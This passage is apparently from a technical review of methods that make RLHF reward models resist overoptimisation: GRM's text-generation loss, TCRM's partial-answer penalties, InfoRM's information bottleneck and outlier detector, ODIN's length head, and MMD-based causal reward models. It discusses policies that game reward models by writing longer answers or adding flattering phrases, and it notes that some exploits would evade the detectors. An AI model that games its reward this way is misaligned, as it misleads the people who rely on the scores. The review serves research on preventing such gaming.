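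The inner problem has the closed-form solution that Rafailov and colleagues gave, and its value is β·log Z(x), averaged over prompts. This creates a difficulty with the zero point. Subtracting a constant from every score lowers the maximum by that constant and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the total could fall for ever. Yang and colleagues therefore assume a "calibration policy" whose answers score zero on average, and later let the preferred answers in the dataset play this role. Apart from a constant, the maximum then becomes

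−β · average of log π_θ(y_w | x)

where π_θ is the optimal policy for the current scores. This is an imitation loss on preferred answers, and it explains where the SFT version comes from.

In this form the term depends on the scores of unlabelled answers, while the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of the labelled pair. Suppose the base model gives three answers equal probability, β is 1, and the reward model scores the preferred answer 2, the rejected one 1 and a third, unlabelled answer 5. The optimal policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 4.7%, so −log π_θ(y_w | x) is 3.07. If the third score drops to 0, the probability rises to 67% and the term falls to 0.41. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313 in both cases.

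The DPO version is derived differently. Yang and colleagues split L_reward into two parts, weighted 1 − α and α, and rewrite the second in terms of π_θ. The second part then has the form of the DPO loss, but its value is unchanged, so this step adds no regularisation.

Yang and colleagues replace π_θ with the language head, which removes the link to the adversarial policy. In the derivation, π_θ follows from the reward model's scores, but the language head has its own output weights and shares only the hidden states with the reward head. If the reward head raises the third answer's score from 0 to 5, the language head's probabilities and the penalty stay the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge relaxing this relationship, because computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers. They also weight the DPO and SFT terms independently, and in practice use only one of them at a time.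 The adversarial argument therefore suggests which losses to try, but it doesn't show that the trained reward model will resist exploitation.

The paper does test one objective that acts on the scores themselves. It drops Z(x) and uses the term −γ·log σ(r_w) to reward high scores on preferred answers. With 400,000 training pairs, the results were mixed but slightly better overall than with the plain loss. With 40,000, there was no improvement. This isn't a fair test of the adversarial idea, because Z(x) is the part that penalises high scores on other answers. Without it, the network can reduce the new term by raising every score by the same amount.

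### Accuracy, and the evidence for distortion

The reward models in the main experiments start from Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-following model from Google, and are trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. Two of the tests use unfamiliar data: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions. In the frozen model, all the pretrained weights stay fixed and only a nonlinear head is trained. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranks correctly, and the GRM results are for its SFT version.

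| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Plain loss | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Plain loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Plain loss | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
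| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM beat the plain loss in all nine comparisons, and in most of them by more on unfamiliar than familiar data. The largest gains are on HHH-Alignment, which has only about 220 comparisons, so chance can easily move a score by three points. The consistency across dataset sizes is more convincing than any single figure. The three versions of L_reg performed similarly with 400,000 pairs, but with 40,000, HHH-Alignment accuracy was 78.7% for SFT, 76.6% for DPO without a reference and 71.6% for DPO.

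Yang and colleagues say their 8,000-pair results demonstrate feature distortion, because fine-tuning the whole network gave worse accuracy on unfamiliar data than leaving it frozen. Fine-tuning did do worse on HHH-Alignment, by about eight comparisons, but the two methods were level on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs or more, fine-tuning was more accurate in every case. Distortion may still occur with more data, because the accuracy gap measures the harm from distortion minus the benefit of adapting the network, and that benefit may have grown.

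A less prominent experiment supports the explanation better. It replaced the preferred answers in the SFT loss with pretraining text from websites, academic papers and books, which contains no information about which answers people prefer. With 400,000 pairs, this worked as well as GRM's usual loss. With 40,000, it still raised accuracy from 68.8% to 70.8% on Unified-Feedback, from 70.3% to 74.5% on HHH-Alignment and from 69.1% to 72.9% on MT-Bench. That is most of GRM's gain on Unified-Feedback and MT-Bench, and half of it on HHH-Alignment. Preserving the ability to model text therefore seems to help a good deal by itself, and imitating preferred answers adds something when data is scarce.

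A more direct check would be to train the head on frozen features first, so that it is no longer random when the rest of the network starts to change. If the main problem is that a random head distorts the features, this should give much of GRM's benefit without a language loss.

GRM's results on RewardBench depended heavily on the text-generation loss and the base model. With Gemma, a linear reward head, α = 0.001 and the SFT loss, GRM raised the average score from 68.2% to 71.5% with 400,000 training pairs and from 64.5% to 69.5% with 40,000. With the reference-free DPO loss instead, the 40,000-pair run scored 61.7%, below the plain loss. The benefit was clearer with Mistral 7B, a larger base model, where GRM scored 78.3% with 40,000 pairs and the plain loss scored 76.3% with 400,000. A fully fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 87.0% with GRM, compared with 84.7% for an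 existing reward model built from the same base model and data.

### Best-of-n, PPO and noisy labels

To test for overoptimisation, Yang and colleagues labelled 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxy reward models on the labelled pairs. They then applied best-of-n to 1,000 held-out prompts, with n up to 405. For proxies based on Mistral 7B, the gold score of the selected answers rose by about 1.5 with GRM and about 0.5 with the plain loss. Once the KL divergence passed 4, the gold score levelled off or fell for some other methods but kept rising with GRM. Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks the answers, so the gain must come from better ranking and not from a change of scale.

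The same proxies then served as rewards for training a Gemma-2B-it policy with PPO. With the other reward models, the gold score began to fall early in the run while the proxy score kept rising, whereas both scores rose with GRM. In GPT-4o's comparisons of the final policies on 100 prompts, the GRM-trained policy won 68% and lost 27% against the policy trained with a plain reward model. With the Mistral-based reward models, it won 73% and lost 21%.

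These runs set the KL coefficient to zero, so score scale affects the comparison of GRM with the plain loss less than it affects the BSR experiments. This also removes the usual protection against the policy drifting too far, and a normal KL penalty might have prevented some of the damage that GRM prevented.

In another test, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training pairs. The other proxies led to more severe overoptimisation than before, while GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. The SFT loss plausibly helps here because an answer wrongly labelled as preferred is usually still fluent text, so imitating it does little harm to the features. Random swaps are easier to handle than real labelling errors, which can consistently favour the same kind of answer, such as long ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic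 noise may not reflect real conditions.

### Results from other groups

Developers of competing methods have since used GRM as a baseline, and their results are less favourable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, SMORM, in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. It also puts a second head on the hidden states, but this head predicts ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. One of their tests closely followed GRM's setup, with 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, the same gold reward model and no KL penalty. In best-of-n with Gemma, GRM did better than the plain loss. Its gold score rose slowly and levelled off, while the plain loss's score fell as n grew. GRM did not prevent overoptimisation under PPO, where its gold score rose quickly and then declined. The plain loss's score also declined under PPO, after a slow rise.

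They also trained reward models on 80,000 pairs from Skywork and then optimised against them on Unified-Feedback prompts, so that the prompts were unfamiliar. With Gemma, GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n as n grew. With Mistral 7B, neither GRM nor the plain loss showed clear overoptimisation.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare policies on 500 prompts, which allows an indirect estimate of GRM's advantage. With 40,000 preference pairs, the SMORM policy beat the plain reward model's policy by 75.7% to 23.8% and GRM's by 69.5% to 30.1%. Dividing the first odds by the second suggests that GRM's policy would beat the plain one in about 58% of decided comparisons. With 400,000 pairs, the estimate is 57%. The equivalent figures in Yang and colleagues' direct comparison were 72% and 78%. The indirect estimates assume that GPT-4o's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model,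 but they suggest that GRM has a real advantage that is smaller than in the direct comparison.

SMORM also learned from attribute ratings that GRM never received, so its lead over GRM can't be credited to the loss alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that next-token prediction conflicts with reward modelling and makes GRM unstable and sensitive to α. The original GRM experiments confirm some sensitivity, since α = 0.1 was too high for good accuracy on unfamiliar data. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem for SMORM doesn't distinguish it from GRM. The theorem relies on a second task adding statistical information about the shared weights, which language modelling would also do. It also assumes that one set of weights is ideal for both tasks, which leaves out any conflict between them.

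*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested GRM on a newer base model, Gemma-2-2B-it. (Its figures for the older Gemma match the original ones and appear to be copied.) The plain loss did much better on this model than on the older one, and GRM added less. With 40,000 pairs, GRM raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.8% on Unified-Feedback, from 84.2% to 85.5% on HHH-Alignment and from 73.3% to 74.2% on MT-Bench. With 400,000 pairs, the gains were about two points on each. The gain of more than eight points on HHH-Alignment was apparently specific to a weaker base model.

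With the older Gemma, GRM did not improve overall accuracy on RM-Bench, scoring 57.1% against 57.3% for the plain loss. Accuracy fell from 33.6% to 32.0% on hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and rose from 76.4% to 78.6% on easy ones. Preserving the pretrained features evidently did not reduce the bias towards elaborate answers.

Duan and colleagues also combined GRM with their own method, which builds each score from a few non-negative factors and adds KL terms to keep the factors sparse. With the newer Gemma and 40,000 pairs, their method reached 77.2% on Unified-Feedback alone and 76.9% with GRM's text-generation loss added. Accuracy also fell slightly on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench but rose a little on RewardBench. If the two methods corrected different faults, their gains should add up, so they probably correct much the same one.

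### Terms on partial answers

GRM trains the hidden states at earlier tokens to predict text, while its reward head learns only from the last token. A standard reward model can produce a score at every token, but training uses only the final one, and the others are close to noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) proposes that each earlier score should equal the average final score over all the ways the answer might continue from that point.

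Write r_k for the score after token k and r_K for the final score. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two penalties for each answer:

lookahead = Σ (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness = Σ (r_k − r_(k+1))²

with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1. In each bracket, training treats the second score as a fixed target. The squared error leads to an average because of a simple property: if half the continuations of a partial answer end at 4 and half at 0, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 2. The smoothness penalty reaches the same result step by step, since each score aims at the expected value of the next one. Reinforcement learning researchers know the two kinds of target as Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets, and use them to train value models, which predict the eventual reward from an unfinished attempt.

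Unlike a size penalty, the lookahead penalty does not increase when all the scores rise by a constant or the final scores spread further apart, provided the earlier scores follow. Fixing the targets matters because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by pulling the final scores together. Nikulkov reports that final accuracy fell faster with free targets as the coefficient rose, but the published tables show the opposite. At a lookahead coefficient of 0.1, accuracy was 88.3% with fixed targets and 90.8% with free ones, and free targets did better at six of the seven settings. Either the tables have swapped labels or the stated reason for fixing the targets is wrong.

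The experiments used 90% of an 80,000-pair Skywork dataset for training and the rest for testing. Middle accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly from the first half of each answer. Each entry gives the result for the plain loss, then for TCRM. The last column is the overall score on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark.

| Base model | Middle accuracy, % | Final accuracy, % | RewardBench 2 |
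|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 → 63.5 | 83.9 → 84.2 | 22.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 → 57.6 | 86.5 → 86.5 | 28.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 → 74.3 | 90.3 → 90.4 | 47.4 → 53.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 → 88.7 | 93.2 → 93.6 | 72.2 → 71.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 → 88.9 | 93.5 → 93.6 | 73.4 → 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 → 84.7 | 92.6 → 92.5 | 67.3 → 68.1 |

The penalties clearly work as intended for partial answers. The abstract somewhat overstates the improvement as "from 50% to 88.9%", since the model that reached 88.9% had a baseline of 60.1%. For complete answers, accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs stayed the same, while RewardBench 2 scores rose substantially for the weakest models and changed by about a point at most for the strongest. When Nikulkov trained Llama 3.1 8B on one of three preference datasets and tested it on another, TCRM's final accuracy was 0.7 points higher on average,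 with differences between −1.6 and +3.7.

In ablations on Llama, the lookahead term accounts for most of the improvement. Used alone at its default coefficient, it raised middle accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9% without lowering final accuracy. The smoothness term alone, also at its default, reached 61.1%. Making either term much stronger harmed the final scores. The partial scores are also not exact averages. The remaining change in the score tends to go in the same direction as the current score, which means that the model adjusts its score too little for the text it has already processed.

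Scores for partial answers can help locate errors. When an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, TCRM's score dropped sharply at the wrong number, while the plain model's scores fluctuated throughout. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first faulty step in a mathematical solution, a TCRM model trained on mathematical data scored 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best comparable method trained only on final outcomes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on step-level labels scored 73.5. TCRM trained on the general Skywork data scored only 23.7.

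The other use is in PPO, which normally trains a separate value model alongside the policy. A TCRM reward model can serve as the value model without further training. This reduced peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, and the policy's KL divergence was 26% lower at a comparable score from an independent reward model. On 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3 Pro preferred the final TCRM policy in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary one in 34.3%. However, the TCRM policy in this comparison came from a variant that adds a small trainable adapter to the value model. This variant saved the same memory but took 2% longer per step, so the comparison doesn't show that the faster version matches the ordinary method in quality.

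## Penalties against length and other irrelevant features

GRM's text-generation loss and Nikulkov's penalties make the hidden states more informative. A score can also be wrong because it depends on information it should ignore, and the length of an answer is the best-studied example. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on human comparisons in which people preferred the longer answer 66% of the time. A model that only counted words would rank about two thirds of those pairs correctly.

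If the longer answer wins 66% of comparisons, a reward model given only which answer is longer would minimise the Bradley-Terry loss by scoring that answer log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66, higher. The labellers may have liked the extra detail rather than the length itself, but the labels don't include their reasons. Formatting and flattery raise scores in the same way when tidy or agreeable answers win more often than they lose.

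A bonus of 0.66 does limited harm as long as the reward model only compares existing answers. It does more harm in policy training, because a policy can add words much more easily than correct information.

A mild penalty on the size of the scores hardly affects a length bonus this small, and a much stronger one would also shrink the part of the score that reflects accuracy. Shifting the scores or multiplying them by a positive constant does not change their correlation with length. Batch-wise centring did shorten one policy's answers, although its formula does not include length. The ChatGLM team balanced the lengths in its training data. The methods below instead add a loss term meant to keep length and other irrelevant features from affecting the score.

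### The information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to filter out irrelevant features without naming them. Their reward model first turns each answer into a random vector S, the latent vector, and computes the score from S alone. They want S to predict the preference label and to contain little else:

maximise I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y)

X is the text, Y is the label and λ is a coefficient. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. The first term rewards information in S about the label, and the second penalises anything more that S reveals about the text once the label is known.

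Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because that would take the distribution of all possible texts. Miao and colleagues therefore maximise a variational bound, a lower limit on the objective that they can estimate from individual training pairs. For each answer, the network produces a mean and a standard deviation for every component of S, and then draws a sample s by adding Gaussian noise of that size to the mean. A small network g turns s into the score. The loss becomes

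loss = −log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) + λ · [KL(S_w ‖ prior) + KL(S_l ‖ prior)]

where S_w and S_l are the latent distributions for the preferred and rejected answers, and the prior is a fixed Gaussian centred on zero. If the prior has a variance of 1, a component with mean m and standard deviation t adds

½ · (m² + t² − 1 − log t²)

to the KL term. A component with m = 0 and t = 1 for every answer costs nothing and reveals nothing. One that takes a mean of 1 for some answers and −1 for others, with t = 0.5, is informative but costs 0.82 per answer.

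This KL term acts on a vector inside the reward model and affects only the reward model's weights, unlike the KL penalty in policy training.

At λ = 0, the network can shrink the noise to nothing, which leaves the plain Bradley-Terry loss. If λ is very large, S follows the prior for every answer and the scores have no relation to the text. Between these extremes, λ determines how reliable a predictor must be before it is worth encoding. Suppose each pair has one long and one short answer, nothing else predicts the label, and a share p of the labels favours the long answer. Encoding length then lowers the total loss only if

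(2p − 1)² > λ

because at most a fraction (2p − 1)² of the information that S holds about length is also information about the label. Miao and colleagues got their best results at λ = 0.1 with 128 components. At that value the threshold is p = 0.66, so length in the comparisons used for *ODIN* would be right on the borderline. A flattering phrase that favoured the preferred answer in 80% of pairs would pass easily.

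The bottleneck therefore removes features that predict the labels weakly, whether or not they are irrelevant to human preferences. Miao and colleagues argue that detail is relevant to those preferences and length alone is not. But their objective measures relevance only by the labels, which length helps to predict. The bottleneck could still remove length if S already contained a better predictor, such as detail, that made length redundant.

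The noise also gives the scores a finite scale. Some samples of s put the two answers in the wrong order, and scaling up all the scores keeps increasing the loss on those samples, so the loss has a finite optimum even on separable data. The noise doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, because g can add any constant to its output.

#### Results with a gold score and with GPT-4

In simulations, Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the data. When they trained a policy against a standard proxy, the policy's gold score eventually fell while its proxy score kept rising, and the label noise made this worse. Both scores kept rising when they trained the policy against InfoRM.

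They also trained policies against the standard proxy at several values of the policy's KL coefficient. Values up to 0.001 helped and larger ones hurt, but none did as well as InfoRM. If the bottleneck had only shrunk the scores, which acts like a larger KL coefficient, one of these settings should have nearly matched InfoRM.

In a second set of experiments, the reward models were trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

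| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no KL penalty | 54.5 to 12.0 | 54.2 to 13.3 | 45.1 to 23.5 |
| Standard, best KL penalty | 49.0 to 19.5 | 44.3 to 11.4 | 38.5 to 26.3 |
| Average of several models' weights | 41.1 to 25.5 | 49.3 to 12.2 | 30.3 to 29.2 |

AlpacaFarm contains prompts unlike the training data, and there the lead over averaged weights almost disappears.

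On a dozen datasets, policies trained against InfoRM also wrote shorter answers than those trained against the standard reward model. This makes InfoRM's wins more convincing, since Chen and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which would have put InfoRM at a disadvantage.

Reward scores can still depend on length even when answers get shorter. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several methods, including InfoRM, on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. The paper's own method had the lowest correlation between score and length, at 0.468, so InfoRM's was higher. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, but the result suggests that a general bottleneck leaves much of the dependence on length in place.

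#### Detecting overoptimisation

Miao and colleagues also used the latent vector to detect overoptimisation. They had GPT-4 mark policy answers that seemed overoptimised because they were too cautious or repetitive, or missed the user's intent. Across 16 datasets, most of these answers were outliers in InfoRM's latent space, far from the starting model's answers. In a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of overoptimisation.

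They turned this into a measure, the Cluster Separation Index. An algorithm groups the policy's answers into clusters, finds the distance d from the centre of each cluster to the nearest answer by the starting model, and computes

index = Σ n · d

where n is the number of answers in the cluster. If 90 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and another 10 form one at a distance of 8, the index is 45 + 80 = 125, and most of it comes from the ten outlying answers. In a run against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping a run when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

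The index measures how far the policy's answers have moved, so a large improvement could also raise it. It will miss exploits that depend on features InfoRM's latent vector doesn't encode.

### InfoRM's successor

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward model's loss but replaces the index with a statistical test. The test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer lies from the average of the starting model's answers, relative to how much those answers vary in each direction. A shift of 0.5 is unremarkable in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but extreme where the standard deviation is 0.05. The new measure is the share of the policy's answers whose distance is statistically significant at the 1% level.

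They also subtract a multiple of this distance from the policy's reward. This discourages outliers during policy training but, like the ordinary KL penalty, does not change the reward model's weights.

The new experiments cover four base models and show that the bottleneck alone is not always enough. On harmlessness prompts, the InfoRM policy did slightly worse than a standard reward model with a KL penalty when the base model was Llama 3 8B, winning 25.1% of comparisons and losing 27.3%. With Qwen2.5 7B, it won 29.7% and lost 37.8%. The Qwen policy did far better on helpfulness prompts, winning 62.1% and losing 14.7%. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on the harmlessness prompts. With the distance penalty added, InfoRM won more of the harmlessness comparisons than it lost for both base models.

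The 2024 results looked better on harmlessness partly because of the prompts. The 2025 experiments used equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, whereas the 2024 results seem to come from a mixture with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. Miao and colleagues describe this mixture as less prone to hacking, and the figures they report for it match those of 2024 almost exactly.

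As a classifier, InfoRM beat the standard model on every unfamiliar benchmark. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench and by 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, and mostly stayed the same on familiar data. A reward model that relied less on style should improve on RM-Bench's hard pairs and lose some accuracy on its easy ones, as happened with batch-wise centring. The overall averages can't show whether InfoRM followed this pattern.

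### Separating length from quality

Chen and colleagues named the unwanted feature and built the loss around it. Their reward model, ODIN, has two linear heads on the same hidden state. One produces a quality score Q and the other a length score L. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of the two:

−log σ((Q_w + L_w) − (Q_l + L_l))

An additional term steers length into one head and out of the other:

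|ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch, which runs from −1 to 1, and length is the number of tokens. The term is smallest, at −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score rises in exact proportion to it. Chen and colleagues apply it separately to the preferred and the rejected answers.

During training, the length head accounts for labellers' preference for long answers, so the quality head learns more from choices that length can't explain. Suppose two answers have equal quality scores and the longer one's length score is 0.66 higher. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in quality scores has magnitude 0.34 if the labeller chose the longer answer and 0.66 if the labeller chose the shorter one. Without the length head, it would be 0.5 in both cases. After training, the length head is discarded and the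 policy is trained on the quality score alone.

A third term, the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weight vectors, pushes the heads towards perpendicular directions. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would trivially satisfy both extra terms, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. Both extra terms have a coefficient of 1.

#### The correlation term on four answers

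Suppose a batch contains four preferred answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the length head's output correlates perfectly with length, so that ρ(L, length) = 1.

| Quality scores, from shortest to longest | ρ(Q, length) | Correlation term |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 1, 0, 3, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, the lengths differ from their average by −150, −50, 50 and 150, and the scores differ from their average by −1, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying each length deviation by the matching score deviation and adding the products gives 300, and dividing by √(50,000 × 2) gives a correlation of 0.95. Adding 100 to every score or multiplying every score by 10 leaves the correlation at 0.95, so a uniform shift or rescaling can't lower the term.

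The last row shows a weakness of correlation, which detects only straight-line relationships. The scores in that row depend entirely on length, since the shortest and longest answers get 2 and the others get 0, yet the correlation is zero.

A penalty on the correlation between length and score can also be reduced without weakening the preference for longer answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 tokens with scores of 1 and 2, and another has answers of 400 and 450 tokens with scores of 3 and 4. The correlation between length and score over all four answers is 0.95. Subtracting 2.14 from both of the second prompt's scores brings it to about zero, but the longer answer still scores higher for each prompt. The subtraction doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt.

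#### What ODIN's reward model still prefers

ODIN made its quality score nearly uncorrelated with length. The correlation was −0.03, and Kendall's τ fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Most of the change came from the correlation term, since τ was already −0.04 without the orthogonality term. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The accuracy figures for different kinds of pair are less reassuring.

| Reward model | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
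|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Correlation term only | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Correlation and orthogonality terms | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When labellers preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. If labellers preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, the figures imply that ODIN scored it higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the plain model. ODIN therefore reduced the preference for length within a prompt much less than the near-zero correlation suggests, possibly because of the free constant for each prompt. Part of the preference could be legitimate, if the longer answers really were better and the model's scores reflected this more consistently than the labellers' choices did.

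#### Length against win rate

To compare policies fairly, Chen and colleagues plotted each one's average length against its win score:

win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses)/n

with GPT-4 judging n answers against those of the starting model, which averaged 220 tokens. They trained many policies with different settings and looked at the best win score at each length, the Pareto front. A policy that wins only by writing more moves along this front without raising it.

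ODIN's front was higher than the plain reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, even though the plain model had a larger search that included length penalties and limits on the reward. This was true with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value network. In a human study, eight students judged answers to 60 prompts from policies whose answers had similar average lengths. They preferred ODIN's answers in all three length groups, by a larger margin when the answers were longer.

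A larger KL coefficient also kept answers short but lowered the win score, because the policy stayed closer to its starting point. Subtracting a fixed amount per token from the reward worked better, though not as well as ODIN. In the first row of the four-answer table, subtracting 0.006 per token would bring the correlation to zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the right amount changes as the answers change during policy training, so a fixed penalty can become too weak or too strong.

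These results are good evidence that ODIN improves the policy, more so than its reward model accuracy would suggest. Comparing policies at equal length also removes most of the advantage a policy could gain from a judge that favours long answers.

### Matching scores across groups

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) starts from a stricter requirement, counterfactual invariance. If an irrelevant feature Z, such as length, changes and everything Z doesn't affect stays the same, the score should not change. Testing this directly would require two versions of each answer that differ only in Z, but it is hard to cut a 100-token answer to 50 tokens without changing anything else. The paper therefore enforces statistical independence between scores and Z, which invariance implies.

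They sort the answers into bins by Z, for example by length, and penalise differences between the score distributions in every pair of bins. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For scores a in one bin and b in another, its square is

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

where a′ and b′ are further draws from the same bins and k measures similarity, for example k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). If the two bins have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. The full loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times the sum over all pairs of bins.

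Unlike a correlation, MMD can detect the pattern 2, 0, 0, 2. If the 100-token answer is in one bin and the 200- and 300-token answers are in another, MMD² between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. With only two bins, the two shorter answers in one and the two longer in the other, MMD would miss the pattern because both bins would contain a 2 and a 0. Using more bins detects more patterns but leaves fewer answers in each. In the length experiments, a batch of 128 pairs split into 30 bins gives about nine answers per bin, so the estimates are noisy.

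MMD is also sensitive to scale. Multiplying the scores by 0.1 reduces it from 1.73 to 0.04 if the similarity function stays the same. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking all the scores, which may affect a policy partly as a larger KL coefficient would.

#### Conditional and unconditional penalties

Wang and colleagues tested a second version, which applies the penalty separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected ones. This matters when Z is correlated with the label. In their flattery experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. A perfect reward model that gave every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 would average 0.8 on answers with the phrase and 0.2 on answers without it. The unconditional penalty would penalise this model even though its scores don't depend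 on the phrase, while the conditional one would not, because all the scores within each group are the same.

To measure flattery, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per test prompt from each trained policy and reported the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. That share was 92.67% with the plain reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

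However, this measure exaggerates the difference between policies. If every prompt had the same rate of flattery, 92.67% would mean the phrase appeared in 99.8% of answers, and 19.78% would mean it appeared in 96.8%. Rates surely vary between prompts, so the real reduction could be much larger, but the published figures don't show whether it is. A policy that flattered in 80% of its answers, the share in its training data, would score almost zero, so a weaker reward signal that left the policy closer to its starting point could also produce a low figure.

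#### Length, concepts and discrimination

The length experiment controls better for this. It compared 60 policies trained against causal reward models, which use the conditional penalty, with 56 policies trained against a plain reward model with various length penalties. Both groups used the same four KL coefficients. The causal reward models gave higher win rates for a given length. With a stronger conditional penalty, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher among 50 samples for the same prompt. This within-prompt comparison is a more direct test than a correlation over the whole dataset.

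To study concept bias, Wang and colleagues trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative, using reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular topic, such as food. The table shows averages over three topics in each dataset, for reviews that mention the topic.

| Reward model | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy | Amazon accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 70.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
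| Conditional penalty | 98.6% | 57.6% | 82.4% |
| Unconditional penalty | 97.7% | 88.0% | 65.3% |

The conditional penalty reduced the measured bias most in nearly every case, by up to 97%. On IMDB, accuracy also fell sharply, to not far above that of random guessing, which has no bias towards any topic. Neither version was best on all three datasets, so developers would have to try both.

In their last test, Wang and colleagues measured discrimination by age, gender and race, dividing about 35,000 preference examples into 60 demographic bins. The overall discrimination score fell from 0.121 with the plain reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one, while GPT-4o's judgements of general quality changed little. Some of the scores behind this average rose, however. When prompts only hinted at gender through a name, the conditional penalty raised the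 score from 0.181 to 0.264.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. A reward model can meet this condition and still be sensitive to length, for example if it raises scores for longer responses on some prompts and lowers them by the same amount on others.

### When length is a sign of quality

Longer answers are often better because they explain more, so a reward model that ignored length completely might undervalue them. ODIN's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and rose by 6.1 points where it was shorter. Overall accuracy fell because the first kind of pair is about twice as common. Chen and colleagues consider this drop small given the bias in the labels, and their quality head can still reward the content that makes an answer long.

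The conditional penalty allows longer answers to score higher on average, as long as the difference reflects the labels. This is appropriate if labellers prefer long answers for their content, but if they like length itself, the penalty preserves part of their bias. No statistic computed from scores, lengths and labels can distinguish these cases.

Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, a method that *CoLD* (2025) summarises, separates the reward into a length part and a quality part, then recombines them differently for each prompt. A long answer can then keep some of its length reward when the prompt asks for a full tutorial, but lose it when the prompt is a yes-or-no question. This seems more sensible than removing the length reward everywhere, but the method has to estimate correctly how much length each prompt needs.

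A harder problem is that someone has to name the unwanted feature in advance. ODIN handles only length, and Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of reward hacking to future work. Wang and colleagues cover more kinds of bias, but they still chose which feature to penalise before each experiment. A policy trained against such a reward model can still exploit a feature nobody thought of. InfoRM doesn't require anyone to name the features, but it can't detect a misleading feature that predicts the labels well.

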